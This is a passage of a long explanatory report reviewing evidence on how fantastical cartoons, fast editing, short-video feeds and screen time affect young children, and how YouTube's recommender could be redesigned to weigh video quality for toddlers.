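Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta have since combined the results of many such experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children’s cognitive resources* that they found no reliable overall effect of pace in 19 studies of 1,431 children aged from 18 months to ten years. Results were worse for attention and impulse control than for planning and problem-solving, so fast editing may still have a narrower effect. In 16 studies of fantasy, covering 1,297 children aged from 18 months to six years, those who had watched impossible events did worse afterwards than those who had watched realistic programmes.

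Hinten told Dolan that this difference was "not especially large" and that the studies disagreed a good deal. Some even found that children did better after fantasy. Namazi and Sadeghi (2024), in *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, reviewed 15 papers on the subject, and a selection shows how mixed the results are:

| What the researchers compared | Children | Result afterwards |
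|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow edits of *Sesame Street* | 72, aged 4 | No difference in play or puzzles |
| Fast and slow edits of a story reading | 70, aged 2 to 4½ | The fast group switched toys more often |
| A fast and a slow episode of *Postman Pat* | 41, aged 3 and 4 | No difference in problem-solving |
| A fantastical and a realistic story, each read in a fast and a slow edit | 187, aged 3½ to 5 | Better impulse control after the fantastical story |
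| A fantastical clip and a video game with the same events | 72, aged 4 and 6 | Worse impulse control after the clip, but not after the game |
| The same clip and game, in another laboratory | 32, aged 3 to 6½ | No change in the ability to switch rules |

One reason for the disagreement is that researchers don't share a definition of either feature. *Tom and Jerry* was the fast cartoon in one experiment, but *The Short-Term Impact of Animation on the Executive Function of Children* (Fan, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) used it as a slow one. *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows* (Li, Hsueh and colleagues, 2020) found that Chinese preschoolers scored lower after watching *Tom and Jerry* than after *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, which represented programmes with few fantastical events. A show about a talking mouse can therefore count as fairly realistic if few of its events break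 the laws of physics. But the *Tom and Jerry* video also had more violence, and it told three short stories while *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* told one. Any of these differences could have affected the children.

Researchers also disagree about whether age matters. Fan and colleagues tested 218 children aged four to seven and found that fantasy did more damage to impulse control in the younger ones. Hinten and colleagues found no such pattern across all the studies.

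### Looney Tunes for toddlers

The most careful test of fantasy used 18-month-olds. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, took pairs of clips from old *Looney Tunes* episodes. One clip in each pair contained an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to dance with himself. The other came from the same episode and had the same characters but no impossible events. The two sets were the same length and had similar amounts of cutting and flicker.

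This matching matters because Essex and colleagues had previously examined the programmes Lillard used and found that the ones that lowered children's scores also had more flicker and visual clutter. The children might have been reacting to those features instead of the fantasy.

Thirty-six toddlers came to the laboratory twice, about a week apart, and watched ordinary clips on one visit and clips of impossible events on the other. Between clips, they played a game in which a distraction appeared on one side of the screen, followed by a reward on the other. Toddlers can gradually learn to ignore the distraction and look straight at the place where the reward will appear. By the last round, the share of trials on which they did this had risen by 45 percentage points on the visit with ordinary clips, but by only 28 points on the visit with impossible events.

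The toddlers were less able to control where they looked after only about seven minutes of cartoons, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the two days was clear only in the last round, when about 25 children were still providing usable data, and Essex and colleagues estimate that the effect was small. They used a single test, and the parents in all but one family had a university degree.

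The experiment also helps explain why fantasy might matter. According to one theory, surprising events keep drawing children's eyes to different parts of the screen until their attention is exhausted. Li and colleagues found some support for this in 20 children, who looked at more things, but more briefly, during the fantastical cartoon. Essex and colleagues found no such difference once they had matched the clips. They think the toddlers were more likely tired from trying to make sense of what they had seen. At 18 months, a child knows enough to notice that a duck can't become several ducks, but can't yet use the story to explain why one did.

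The evidence that fast editing harms self-control is weak. The evidence that impossible events reduce self-control for a short time is better, since several teams have found the effect in different countries and with different cartoons. But other studies have not found it, and nobody fully understands why.

### Does a short-term effect become a lasting one?

Lillard and Peterson did not measure how long the effect lasted, and Hinten thinks it is probably brief. A child may struggle to follow instructions straight after watching, such as when a parent turns off the tablet and asks them to put on their shoes. This could be a nuisance for the parent, but it isn't damage to the child's development.

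Lillard and Peterson argued that if television has long-term effects on executive function, it should also have small short-term effects. That is reasonable, but a short-term effect doesn't imply a long-term one. A child who is tired after an hour in the playground isn't becoming less fit. Essex and colleagues suggest that the effort of resolving a strange event might benefit children in some cases, though they also warn that the harm could grow with the amount watched.

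Experiments of this kind can't settle the question, because they last for minutes and the researcher chooses the programme. At home, children often pick what they watch, keep watching for longer, and may have a parent or sibling to talk to about it. Hinten is preparing a study to see whether watching particular programmes as a toddler predicts later executive function, using data from Growing Up in New Zealand, which follows children over many years.

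### Short videos

AI-generated videos often reach children through a feed of short clips, and the feed itself may affect them. Every half minute or so, the child sees new characters in a new place. None of the cartoon experiments reproduced this. In most of them, children watched a single programme or story.

Most research on short videos is not about young children. *Taming the endless scroll*, a review by Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), looked for studies of anyone from toddlers to 25-year-olds. It found 42, and all except one earlier review were about adolescents or students. Heavy users, typically those who watched for at least four hours a day, reported more inattention and impulsive behaviour. But 88% of the studies surveyed people only once, and none used app or device records to check how much people had watched. The reviewers rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and the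 other 30 as very low.

Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues (2025), in *Short‐Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, surveyed the guardians of somewhat younger, school-age children at a hospital in Thailand. Children who used more short video had more symptoms of inattention. The guardians were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether the videos caused the inattention or inattentive children were drawn to the videos. Some of the children were also patients, who may differ from children in general.

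Radesky worries that a nonstop feed of new things affects young children's ability to regulate their attention, but supports this with research on adults. The concern is reasonable because children under five have the weakest control over their attention, and a feed gives them fewer natural places to stop than a programme that ends. But a result from teenagers who watch for four hours a day is weak evidence about a three-year-old who watches for fifteen minutes.

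### Hours in front of a screen

Researchers have studied children's total screen time far more. Panayotova and Yakabova (2026), in *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, reviewed 43 studies of children aged two to five. The most consistent finding was that children with more screen time had weaker language skills, especially in spoken vocabulary. They also tended to do worse on measures of attention and some measures of executive function. Results for general cognitive ability were more mixed.

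Panayotova and Yakabova did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured screen time and development in too many different ways. Most of the studies relied on parents' estimates of their child's viewing, and parents may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. The reviewers also registered their methods only after choosing the studies, which makes it harder to check that the results didn't influence their choices.

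Earlier reviews suggest that the number of hours is only part of the story. Panayotova and Yakabova describe three of them:

- Madigan and colleagues found that children had weaker language if they watched more or if a television was often on in the background. Children who watched educational programmes, or watched with an adult, had stronger language.
- Bustamante and colleagues looked only at executive function in children under six, and found no overall link with total screen time.
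- Mallawaarachchi and colleagues combined 100 studies of children under six. The links with thinking skills and with social and emotional development varied with the type of content, whether the television was on in the background, and whether an adult watched too.

A study that counts only the hours a child spends watching a screen would miss the effects of background television. A toddler playing on the floor while a parent watches the news may hardly look at the screen, but the noise can interrupt the child's play, and the parent may talk less.

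Content may also matter for self-control. Woods and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers who had started watching television as babies had weaker executive function, but high-quality programmes that modelled kind behaviour seemed to offset the risk. In another study they cite, young children who watched more educational content were less likely to develop problems such as being unable to stop watching. Like the findings about hours, these are correlations and have the same weakness.

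### Three explanations for one set of figures

An invented example shows the weakness. Suppose a survey of 1,000 three-year-olds finds that 100 of the 400 who watch a lot of video are late talkers (25%), as are 100 of the 600 who watch little (about 17%). A newspaper could truthfully report that heavy viewers are one and a half times as likely to be late talkers, but at least three different explanations would produce these figures.

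The first is confounding, which means that something else affects both the viewing and the language. Suppose half of the families have plenty of time and money, and half are under strain. In the comfortable families, 100 of the 500 children are heavy viewers, and one child in ten is a late talker regardless of viewing. In the strained families, 300 of the 500 are heavy viewers, and three in ten are late talkers, again regardless of viewing. In total, 100 of the 400 heavy viewers (10 comfortable and 90 strained) and 100 of the 600 light viewers (40 and 60) are late talkers, so late talking is more common among heavy viewers even though video has had no effect on any child.

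The second explanation is reverse causation, in which late talking leads to more viewing. Suppose that all the families are alike and 200 of the children are late talkers for reasons unrelated to screens. A child who can't say what they want may be harder to settle, so parents reach for the tablet more often. If half of the late talkers become heavy viewers, but only 300 of the other 800 children do, the survey gives the same result.

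The third is displacement, in which video harms children by replacing something better. Suppose that about 17% of all children would be late talkers without any video, including about 67 of the 400 heavy viewers. For half of the 400, video replaces conversation with an adult, which doubles their risk. For the other half, it replaces time spent playing alone, which doesn't change their risk. The extra risk produces another 33 late talkers, which again brings the total to 100.

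The explanations lead to different advice for parents. If the first or second is right, cutting down on video would not help any of the children talk sooner. If the third is right, up to 33 children would talk sooner, but only if their parents used the time to talk to them.

Researchers try to control for confounding by comparing children from similar families. In the first example, that would work perfectly if they knew which families were under strain, but income and education are only rough signs of it. If the researchers put one family in five in the wrong group, the comparison would remove only about a third of the gap, even though video caused none of it. Heavy viewers would still appear more likely to be late talkers, by about five or six percentage points in each group.

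In Woods and colleagues' sample, two-year-olds who watched YouTube spent about twice as long each day watching television and videos as those who didn't. They were also more likely to have a single parent, and their parents reported more symptoms of depression. Any of these differences could affect a child's development, regardless of what the videos contain.

Toddlers' behavior may also affect whether they watch YouTube. Among toddlers who couldn't complete a single round of the snack test, 89% watched YouTube, compared with 70% of the others. YouTube may have made them restless, or parents of restless toddlers may use YouTube more. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their data, so the difference may also be due to chance.

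A trial could separate the explanations by randomly choosing which families get help to reduce viewing, then testing the children's language some months later. Panayotova and Yakabova call for stronger studies of this kind. The link between long hours of viewing and poorer language is fairly well established, but the evidence that viewing is the cause is much weaker. Probably the most convincing reason to expect some harm is that viewing displaces time with people, from whom a baby learns far more than from a screen. This would apply to a good programme as well as to slop.

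### Which children see the worst videos?

If poor-quality videos affect development, some groups of children may be more exposed than others. Radesky told the Brookings Institution webinar in July 2026 that her lab had compared the recent YouTube histories of children from different ethnic groups. The average quality score was lowest in Black families, slightly higher in Hispanic families and highest in white families. She had not yet submitted the paper to a journal, and she gave no scores or sample size.

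The published evidence is less clear. Woods and colleagues gave each video points for educational content and good role models, and took points away for features such as distracting effects and branded products. The average score was 0.41 for children of white parents and 0.06 for children of parents from ethnic minorities. Individual children's scores ran from −2.7 to 3.5, so this gap was small and could easily have been chance. It shrank by about half after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences. But they had video links from only 158 children and put all minorities into one group, which could have hidden a difference between Black and Hispanic families. The newer analysis may be more precise, or it may partly reflect income.

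In the published study, income and childcare attendance both predicted the quality of the videos children watched. Children who did not go to childcare watched better videos than those who did, perhaps because their parents had more time to supervise or were using videos to make up for the lack of a nursery.

Radesky doesn't blame parents for the differences, because the algorithm selects so much of what children watch on YouTube. Woods and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations drive 70% of viewing on YouTube, though it is from 2018 and covers all ages. A recommender could widen a gap between families in several ways without using any information about race. The parent's own viewing may shape what the recommender offers a child on the same account. A parent working two jobs may also have less time than other parents to search for good programmes and remove bad ones from the feed,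 and may have to accept whatever comes next. The recommender then treats what played as a sign of what the family likes and offers more of it.

Nobody has shown that this happens to toddlers. The difference could also come from what parents choose, or from which programmes feature children who look like theirs. Researchers could isolate the recommender's effect by using test accounts that differ only in the parent's viewing history.

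Radesky suspects that AI-generated videos reach children in poorer families more often. If so, the videos' effects will be harder to measure, because children who watched a lot of them would also tend to come from families under more strain.

### Does it matter that AI made the video?

Even the experiments on fantasy can't show that a video is worse for a child because AI made it, but they do suggest that many AI videos are tiring to watch. The clips that Essex and colleagues showed to toddlers contained one impossible event about every 17 seconds. The AI version of "Old MacDonald" has an exploding egg and a horse with arms within four seconds. If toddlers get tired from trying to explain such events, that clip gives them more to explain and no story to help. But events could also make so little sense that children stop trying to explain them, and the effect might then be smaller. An impossible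 event should have the same effect whether a human or an AI model animated it.

Some experts go further. Radesky writes that AI slop exploits young children's "brain plasticity", the developing brain's capacity to change in response to what it takes in, and that young children are "neurologically primed" to accept what they see on a screen. But young brains respond this way to everything a child sees and hears, including *Sesame Street*, so plasticity doesn't show that a particular kind of video has a lasting effect. The research on preschoolers' scepticism also suggests that they don't accept everything.

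On August 10, 2026, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research on terrorists' use of the internet, posted an essay about violent AI videos on TikTok. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes cartoon carrots and potatoes that shoot, saw and blow up one another. A few of the videos imitate Islamic State propaganda, including one in which a "Carrot Khalifah" promises that the Carrot State will rise again. The essay comes from an Italian research group that monitors extremists online, and its evidence is a selection of videos and their comments.

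A week later, Euronews published *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026). The headline attributes this to a "study", and the page's web address uses "causes" instead of "could cause". But The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* pointed out that the essay involved no tests of thinking or memory, no sample of children and no control group. Pugnana uses "brain rot" in its popular sense, for the effects of watching a lot of fast, meaningless media, and not as a diagnosis.

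The Next Web was too generous to the essay when it put most of the blame on the coverage, arguing that the essay uses conditional wording throughout. The essay does say that the videos "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate". But it also states as fact that the milder fruit videos "already normalise exaggerated forms of aggression", and that slop pushes users towards increasingly extreme material. It offers no evidence about viewers for either claim.

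The essay is also about older viewers. Pugnana worries that young people might drift into extremist communities through the comments, which is unlikely to happen to a two-year-old. But a toddler might well be frightened by a video of a carrot sawing up a potato, and that is reason enough to keep such videos away from small children, whether or not they cause cognitive decline.

Reports of good research have a milder version of the same problem. According to the headline on Dolan's article, fantastical content "depletes children's cognitive resources", but in the article Hinten warns against concluding that *SpongeBob* or fantasy is bad, because the experiments were so unlike ordinary viewing.

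### What parents are advised to do

Health organisations had to give advice before researchers could answer most of these questions. Essex and colleagues describe a broad consensus among leading bodies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the World Health Organization, that parents and carers should limit and monitor screen time in early childhood. They add that the evidence remains equivocal and that the consensus responds to possible harm. This caution is sensible for babies, who have little to gain from video.

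The American Academy of Pediatrics has since moved away from treating screen time as the only issue. According to Woods and colleagues, its 2026 policy statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, attributes a child's media use to the child's character, the family's situation and the design of digital services. This gives companies some of the responsibility that a time limit leaves entirely to parents.

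Panayotova and Yakabova recommend something similar for children aged two to five. They want advice to cover what children watch, whether a television is on in the background, whether an adult joins in, and whether screens are replacing sleep, play, reading or conversation. They also want it to avoid stigmatising families. Telling parents that conversation would be better does little to help those who rely on YouTube because they have no childcare.

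Radesky tries to be realistic with the families in her clinic. At the webinar, she suggested keeping the screen in a shared room with the sound on, so an adult can hear what the recommender has chosen. She also suggested watching at the same time each day, such as while dinner is cooking, so the child doesn't ask for videos whenever they are bored. She tells parents to hide Shorts where they can, and says it is fine to give up YouTube altogether, as some have. Others ignore the feed and use YouTube only to find programmes they loved as children, such as *Little Bear* or *The Backyardigans*. Radesky likes this approach because parents are more likely to sit down and watch a programme that means something to them.

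## Can a recommender be aimed at a young child's wellbeing?

A platform can aim a recommender at something other than engagement with a small change to its formula, but deciding what to aim at is much harder. A toddler can't say which videos were worth watching, the parent may not have seen them, and any effect on development takes months to show. No published study appears to have ranked videos for children under five by something other than engagement and then measured how the children fared.

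### From billions of videos to one

YouTube has far too many videos to score them all every time a song ends. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system that splits the job in two. A candidate-selection model first picks a few hundred videos, using the viewer's watch history, searches, location and demographic details. A ranking model then scores each of them, and the highest scorers appear on the screen. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the score was an estimate of how long the viewer would watch. For a single video, that is:

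expected minutes = chance of a click × average minutes watched after a click

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) explains that YouTube was by then predicting several kinds of behaviour at once. Clicking, rating and commenting each give an incomplete picture of what a viewer gets from a video, so YouTube predicted them separately and combined the predictions into a final score. In the simplest version, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, chosen according to the company's view of what matters, and adds up the results.

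Kumthekar and colleagues also tried to correct for selection bias, which arises because viewers can respond only to the videos they are offered. This is a particular problem with small children because, if a two-year-old watches whatever plays, their viewing history is largely a record of past recommendations.

Many platforms then re-rank the list, moving some videos up or down for reasons that the score leaves out, such as variety.

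YouTube now uses PLUM, a system built on Google's Gemini language models, to select candidates for both Shorts and longer videos (He, Heldt and colleagues, *PLUM*, 2025). Each video gets a short code that reflects its content and which other videos people watch with it. From the sequence of codes for a viewer's roughly 100 most recent videos, the model learns to predict the code of the video they will click next. Clicks that score well on a reward handwritten by YouTube's engineers appear more often in training. A model like this may be able to distinguish a story from a string of exploding eggs, but its training teaches it to use that distinction only to predict clicks.

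The ranking stage is changing too. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini agents that propose changes to YouTube's ranking model, including to the reward it learns from. One agent tests ideas on past data, and another sends the most promising to live experiments, where results take days or weeks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get better at earning a badly designed reward while leaving viewers less satisfied. They describe the ultimate goal as long-term satisfaction in some places and long-term engagement in others, and they don't name the measures that decide whether a change succeeds. The difference between satisfaction and engagement may matter little for adults, but it is the central problem in recommending videos to toddlers.

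### What YouTube uses to choose for children

YouTube Kids bases its recommendations on what the child has watched and searched for. YouTube says in *Recommended videos on YouTube Kids* that an algorithm chooses them from the videos the parent's settings allow, and that nobody reviews its choices. An identifier links the watch and search history to the child's profile or to that copy of the app, according to the app's January 2026 privacy notice. Parents can pause or clear this history. New users start with categories that the YouTube Kids team curates and get no personalised recommendations until the app has some history, the marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2026.

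YouTube's *How YouTube recommendations work* states that on main YouTube, the video now playing is the main signal for what comes next, while the home page relies mostly on watch history. One nursery rhyme played on a parent's account may therefore be enough to bring up another. The page also lists searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys as signals. YouTube's FAQ on Made for Kids videos does not list the signals that rank them, but its *Best practices for kids & family content* states that high-quality Made for Kids videos rise in recommendations, so the ranking may already include some measure of quality. None of these pages gives the weights of the signals.

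YouTube's notice for its Kids app shows that it uses children's behavioural data to recommend videos, and YouTube describes the same practice for supervised children's accounts on the main service. It has switched off personalised advertising, but not personalised recommendations. This contradicts Rachel Franz of Fairplay, who told the Brookings Institution webinar that US protections prevent YouTube from using the data in this way. Tracking Exposed (2022) also found signs that YouTube was still personalising recommendations for logged-out viewers it had profiled as under 18. When the auditors imitated very young viewers by watching programmes such as *Peppa Pig*, YouTube recommended more videos for preschoolers.

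### Adding quality to the score

Suppose a recommender must choose between a gentle story and a surprise-egg clip, and reviewers have rated the quality of each from 0 to 1.

| | Chance of a click | Minutes after a click | Expected minutes | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Egg clip | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the recommender ranks by expected minutes, the egg clip wins by 3.0 to 1.8. The platform could instead multiply quality by a weight, *w*, and add it to the score. The story then comes first if:

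1.8 + 0.9*w* > 3.0 + 0.1*w*

0.8*w* > 1.2

*w* > 1.5

A weight of 1.5 means that the platform would give up 1.5 minutes of expected viewing to move from the worst possible quality to the best. With a weight of 2, the story ranks above the egg clip, with a score of 3.6 to 3.2. Each time the platform shows the story instead of the egg clip, it loses 1.2 minutes of expected viewing and the associated advertising.

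Engagement doesn't always favour the worse video. The egg clip wins because children are twice as likely to tap on it. With autoplay, nobody has to tap, so if children watched each video for as long as before, the story would win even without the quality score, with six minutes of viewing to the egg clip's five.

The result also depends on how easily a creator can raise the quality score. Suppose the maker of the egg clip adds the alphabet, and an automated rater raises the clip's score from 0.1 to 0.5. The weight would then have to exceed 3 to put the story first. If the clip scored 0.9, no weight would be enough.

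### Why volume beats a noisy score

Any quality score contains errors, so someone who uploads a thousand clips has a thousand chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose the clips are all equally bad, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. About one error in 1,000 will be more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the highest score in a batch of 1,000 clips will be, on average, 3.2 standard deviations too high.

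| Clips uploaded | Average error in the luckiest clip's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard deviations |

If random error in the quality scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest-scoring of 1,000 egg clips will get about 0.75 instead of 0.1. The weight on quality needed to rank the story first then rises from 1.5 to about 8. At that weight, quality would outweigh almost everything else, including whether the child likes the video.

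This is how the "brute force" strategy that Stanusch et al. described can succeed even when a recommender is designed to reward quality. The newest systems may make it easier. He et al. counted the different videos that made up 95% of what each system showed viewers, and for Shorts the count was 13 times as high with PLUM as with the older model. This wider range helps a small channel with a careful lesson on volcanoes, but it may also give an obscure slop video a better chance of being shown.

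Real errors are partly correlated because clips made from one template tend to share them. Shared errors make a single extreme score less likely, but they can raise or lower the scores of the whole batch.

When the recommender overestimates how long children will watch a clip, it can correct the mistake, because they swipe away and the estimate comes down. But viewing data won't show that it has overestimated a clip's quality, since children may watch a bad clip to the end, so someone has to check the quality.

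The platform could do this by judging each clip partly on its channel's record. Suppose reviewers check a sample and find that the egg channel's videos average 0.1. If the channel's average counts for four-fifths of each clip's score, and the clip's own rating for one-fifth, the lucky clip falls from 0.75 to 0.23. If the story's channel averages 0.9, a weight of about 1.8 is again enough. But a new channel has no record. If the platform gives it a high starting score, slop makers will keep opening new channels, but a low starting score will hold back honest newcomers.

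### Toddlers can't answer a survey

YouTube knows that watch time is an imperfect measure. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," Beaupré, a YouTube director, said in an interview reported by PPC Land. YouTube usually addresses this by asking viewers. A spokeswoman told Fortune that recommendations had focused since 2016 on satisfaction, which YouTube judged by surveys, shares and likes.

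Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the recommender for more than a decade, explained the surveys in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Viewers don't fill in a survey for every video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict the rest. It holds back some answers from training to check the predictions.

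None of this works for a two-year-old, who can't read the question or understand what it means to regret watching a video. A toddler who taps five stars may just enjoy tapping, and a parent who answers may have only heard the video from another room. The model could still produce a prediction for the child, but it would predict how adults with a similar watch history would answer. YouTube couldn't check the prediction because it has no answers from toddlers to compare it with.

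The newer language models have the same problem. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a system that summarizes each viewer's interests. In a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform, over 80% said that the label it gave to a group of videos closely matched what they had watched, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. Some users complained that the system had inferred an interest from something they had watched only occasionally. An adult can correct that mistake. If a toddler uses the same account, the system may also mistake the toddler's interests for the adult's.

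Clicks are also a poor signal of what a toddler wants to watch. Goodrow reasons that people wouldn't click on something they don't want to watch, but a toddler may tap the screen to see what happens.

### Inconsistent preferences

Even adults don't always want what they watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume that each viewer has two decision-making systems. An impulsive system takes the next item whenever that item is tempting enough. Otherwise, a reflective system decides by comparing the value of continuing with the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The platform sees how long the person stays but can't tell which system kept them there.

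A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose a viewer has already got everything they are going to get out of a session, and each new clip tempts the impulsive system with probability *p*. The viewer keeps watching until a clip fails to tempt them. On average, the number of extra clips is:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The viewer watches one more clip than they should if *p* is 0.5, and nine more if *p* is 0.9. A platform that made its clips more tempting would see much longer sessions and could easily think it had improved the service.

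Adults have some protection because they use the reflective system to decide whether to open the app again. Some of those who regret their sessions will stop coming back, so long-term measures such as return visits can provide information about value that watch time doesn't.

With a toddler, the two systems are partly divided between child and parent. The child is tempted by the next clip, while the parent decides whether to open the app and when to close it. But the parent often isn't watching, so they may not know anything is wrong. Allison Sims learned about the disturbing Shorts only from the watch history.

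A parent's choices also reflect more than what they think is good for the child. Someone who puts on the same channel at six every evening has shown that it keeps the child busy while they cook. They may also have chosen it because it is free, because the child screams for it, or because they loved the programme themselves. Even a parent who is thinking only about learning can be wrong, as the vocabulary DVD study showed.

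A recommender that learned from parents' choices would serve parents' needs, which also deserve some weight. Needing twenty minutes to make dinner is a good reason to turn on a video, but a story that holds the child's attention would work just as well as an egg clip. The platform could let the parent decide how long the child watches and use the recommender only to fill that time well. The recommender would then compare videos the child is happy to watch by their quality per minute, so making the session longer wouldn't improve a video's score.

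### Ways to change what plays

A platform could change the catalogue, the ranking or how a session ends. Uploaders or children can get around most of these changes, and each has its own drawbacks.

| Change | What it aims for | Main cost | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-vetted catalogue | Videos that reviewers think are good | Reviewers' time, and less room for small creators | Win approval, then post something worse |
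| Learned quality score | Videos similar to ones reviewers rated highly | Mistakes across millions of videos | Copy the features that score well |
| Parent ratings | Videos that parents approve of | Parents' time, and few answers | Buy ratings or ask fans for them |
| Upload limit for each channel | Fewer chances of a lucky score | Penalises honest channels that post often | Open more channels |
| Autoplay off | A decision before each video | Interrupts the parent | Long compilations and tempting thumbnails |
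| Natural stopping points | Ending when the story ends | Less viewing, and someone must identify the endings | Stories that never quite end |
| Session limit | Less viewing in total | May stop a story halfway through | Switch to another app or device |

A vetted catalogue could be feasible even for a service with billions of videos, because a child needs very few of them. Suppose reviewers approve 20,000 videos with an average length of ten minutes. That is more than 3,300 hours, or nine years of viewing at an hour a day, and small children like to watch the same things repeatedly. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends half an hour on each video, the reviewing costs $300,000, not counting time spent on rejected videos. Building a separate catalogue in each of 50 languages, with two reviewers for every video, would cost $30 million on the same basis. These figures are invented, but they show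 that reviewers only have to find enough good videos, not keep up with uploads.

YouTube Kids already lets parents restrict a child to videos they have approved, or turn off search, which limits the child to channels that YouTube Kids has verified, according to YouTube's *Important info for parents about YouTube Kids*. The first option leaves the reviewing to parents, and the second depends on channels continuing to post the kind of videos that got them verified. Any catalogue also reflects the taste of the people who choose it. *Towards Goldilocks Zone in Child-centered AI* (Chowdhury, 2023) observed that the videos on YouTube Kids largely reflected Western cultures, and recommended involving parents and children in the app's design.

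A learned quality score can cover many more videos. YouTube built one for misinformation. Trained evaluators rate some videos for accuracy and other qualities, and a model uses those ratings to score the rest of the site. Evaluators could rate preschool videos in the same way, using criteria like those of Woods and colleagues.

A language model could also re-rank videos according to written instructions. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political videos. The researchers asked three language models to reorder the videos that YouTube would have recommended for 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 American adults. When the instructions mentioned only the viewer's interests, two of the models moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos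 before. When the instructions also asked for more varied views and less extreme material, all three models moved those videos down. The new lists still matched people's interests better than YouTube's order.

This is promising, because a platform could write "prefer complete stories" as easily as "avoid conspiracy theories". But no viewers watched the videos in the new order. The models also worked from short summaries of each video's transcript, which would be a serious weakness with nursery rhymes. A transcript of the car song might include "green means right", but it wouldn't show that the children have no seatbelts, so a reviewer of toddlers' videos, whether human or AI, has to look at the pictures.

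Quality scores can have side effects too. YouTube once changed its algorithm to promote children's channels it considered higher quality and suppress others, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechRadar's *YouTube update floods adults' feeds with strange cartoons and nursery rhymes*. Cartoons then appeared in the feeds of adults who had shown no interest in them. One Reddit user marked every cartoon "not interested" and cleared their history, but the cartoons came back.

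Parent ratings would be more useful if the platform showed parents a random half-minute from the middle of a video their child had watched. Parents wouldn't have to watch the whole video, and the maker couldn't get good ratings just by putting the best part first. The platform would still hear mostly from parents with time to answer, who may not be the ones whose children watch the worst videos.

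Upload limits address the volume problem directly. Limiting a maker to 10 clips instead of 1,000 reduces the error in the luckiest score from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.5. But someone with 100 channels could still upload 1,000 clips, so the platform would have to apply the limit to each owner rather than each channel. Chowdhury wrote in 2023 that YouTube allowed 30 uploads a day from each account. Jo Jo Funland later averaged about 48 a day, so either the limit had changed or it didn't apply to that channel.

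Chowdhury proposes a more radical change: that platforms stop using collaborative filtering for children. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar viewers have watched. Chowdhury compares it with a library, where a child who glances at a book on knitting cats won't find the desk covered in cat books on the next visit. The comparison is good, but other children's viewing also provides useful information, such as which stories three-year-olds can follow. Without it, a platform might fall back on popularity, which would favour the videos that the old recommender promoted. Using this information only to choose within a vetted catalogue would keep much of the benefit with less of the risk.

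### Helping a child to stop

Turning off autoplay seems to be the simplest change, but its effect depends on who chooses the next video. If a parent chooses, the choice is deliberate, but a toddler holding a tablet full of thumbnails will tap the most tempting picture. In the worked example, the egg clip would then beat the story, which had won by six minutes to five. Autoplay should therefore end on a plain goodbye screen with nothing to tap.

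Franz told the Brookings webinar that young children need natural starting and stopping points to help them disengage. The YouTube Kids timer locks the app when time runs out, but this can cut off a story just before it ends. A better version would let the parent ask for "about 20 minutes", and the recommender would choose two or three stories that fit and then stop. The platform would have to count minutes as well as videos, since some compilations that toddlers watch last for hours.

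The model of inconsistent preferences suggests that a break might help because it interrupts the run of tempting clips and gives the reflective system a chance to act. A two-year-old relies mostly on a parent for that reflection, so the break has to come when the parent expects it. Otherwise the child may find another app.

### Evidence from rankings that don't follow engagement

Almost all the field evidence comes from services for adults or general audiences, and much of it from the companies themselves.

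YouTube has sometimes accepted a loss on one measure to improve another. Goodrow reported that views fell by 20% when the recommender first took watch time into account in 2012. YouTube later demoted sensational tabloid-style videos and found that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false medical cures, and Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

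These results show that a platform can reduce a category of video without driving its audience away, but the tabloid result may not apply to toddlers. Adults find some sensational videos upsetting and may leave because of them, whereas a toddler may enjoy exploding eggs and has no other service to go to. YouTube also reported only how much people watched, so we can't tell whether they were better off.

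Removing engagement from the ranking doesn't guarantee better content. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some adult users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the services but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change measurably. A chronological feed would work particularly badly for toddlers' videos, since a channel that posts every half hour would always be near the top.

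### Choosing a proxy

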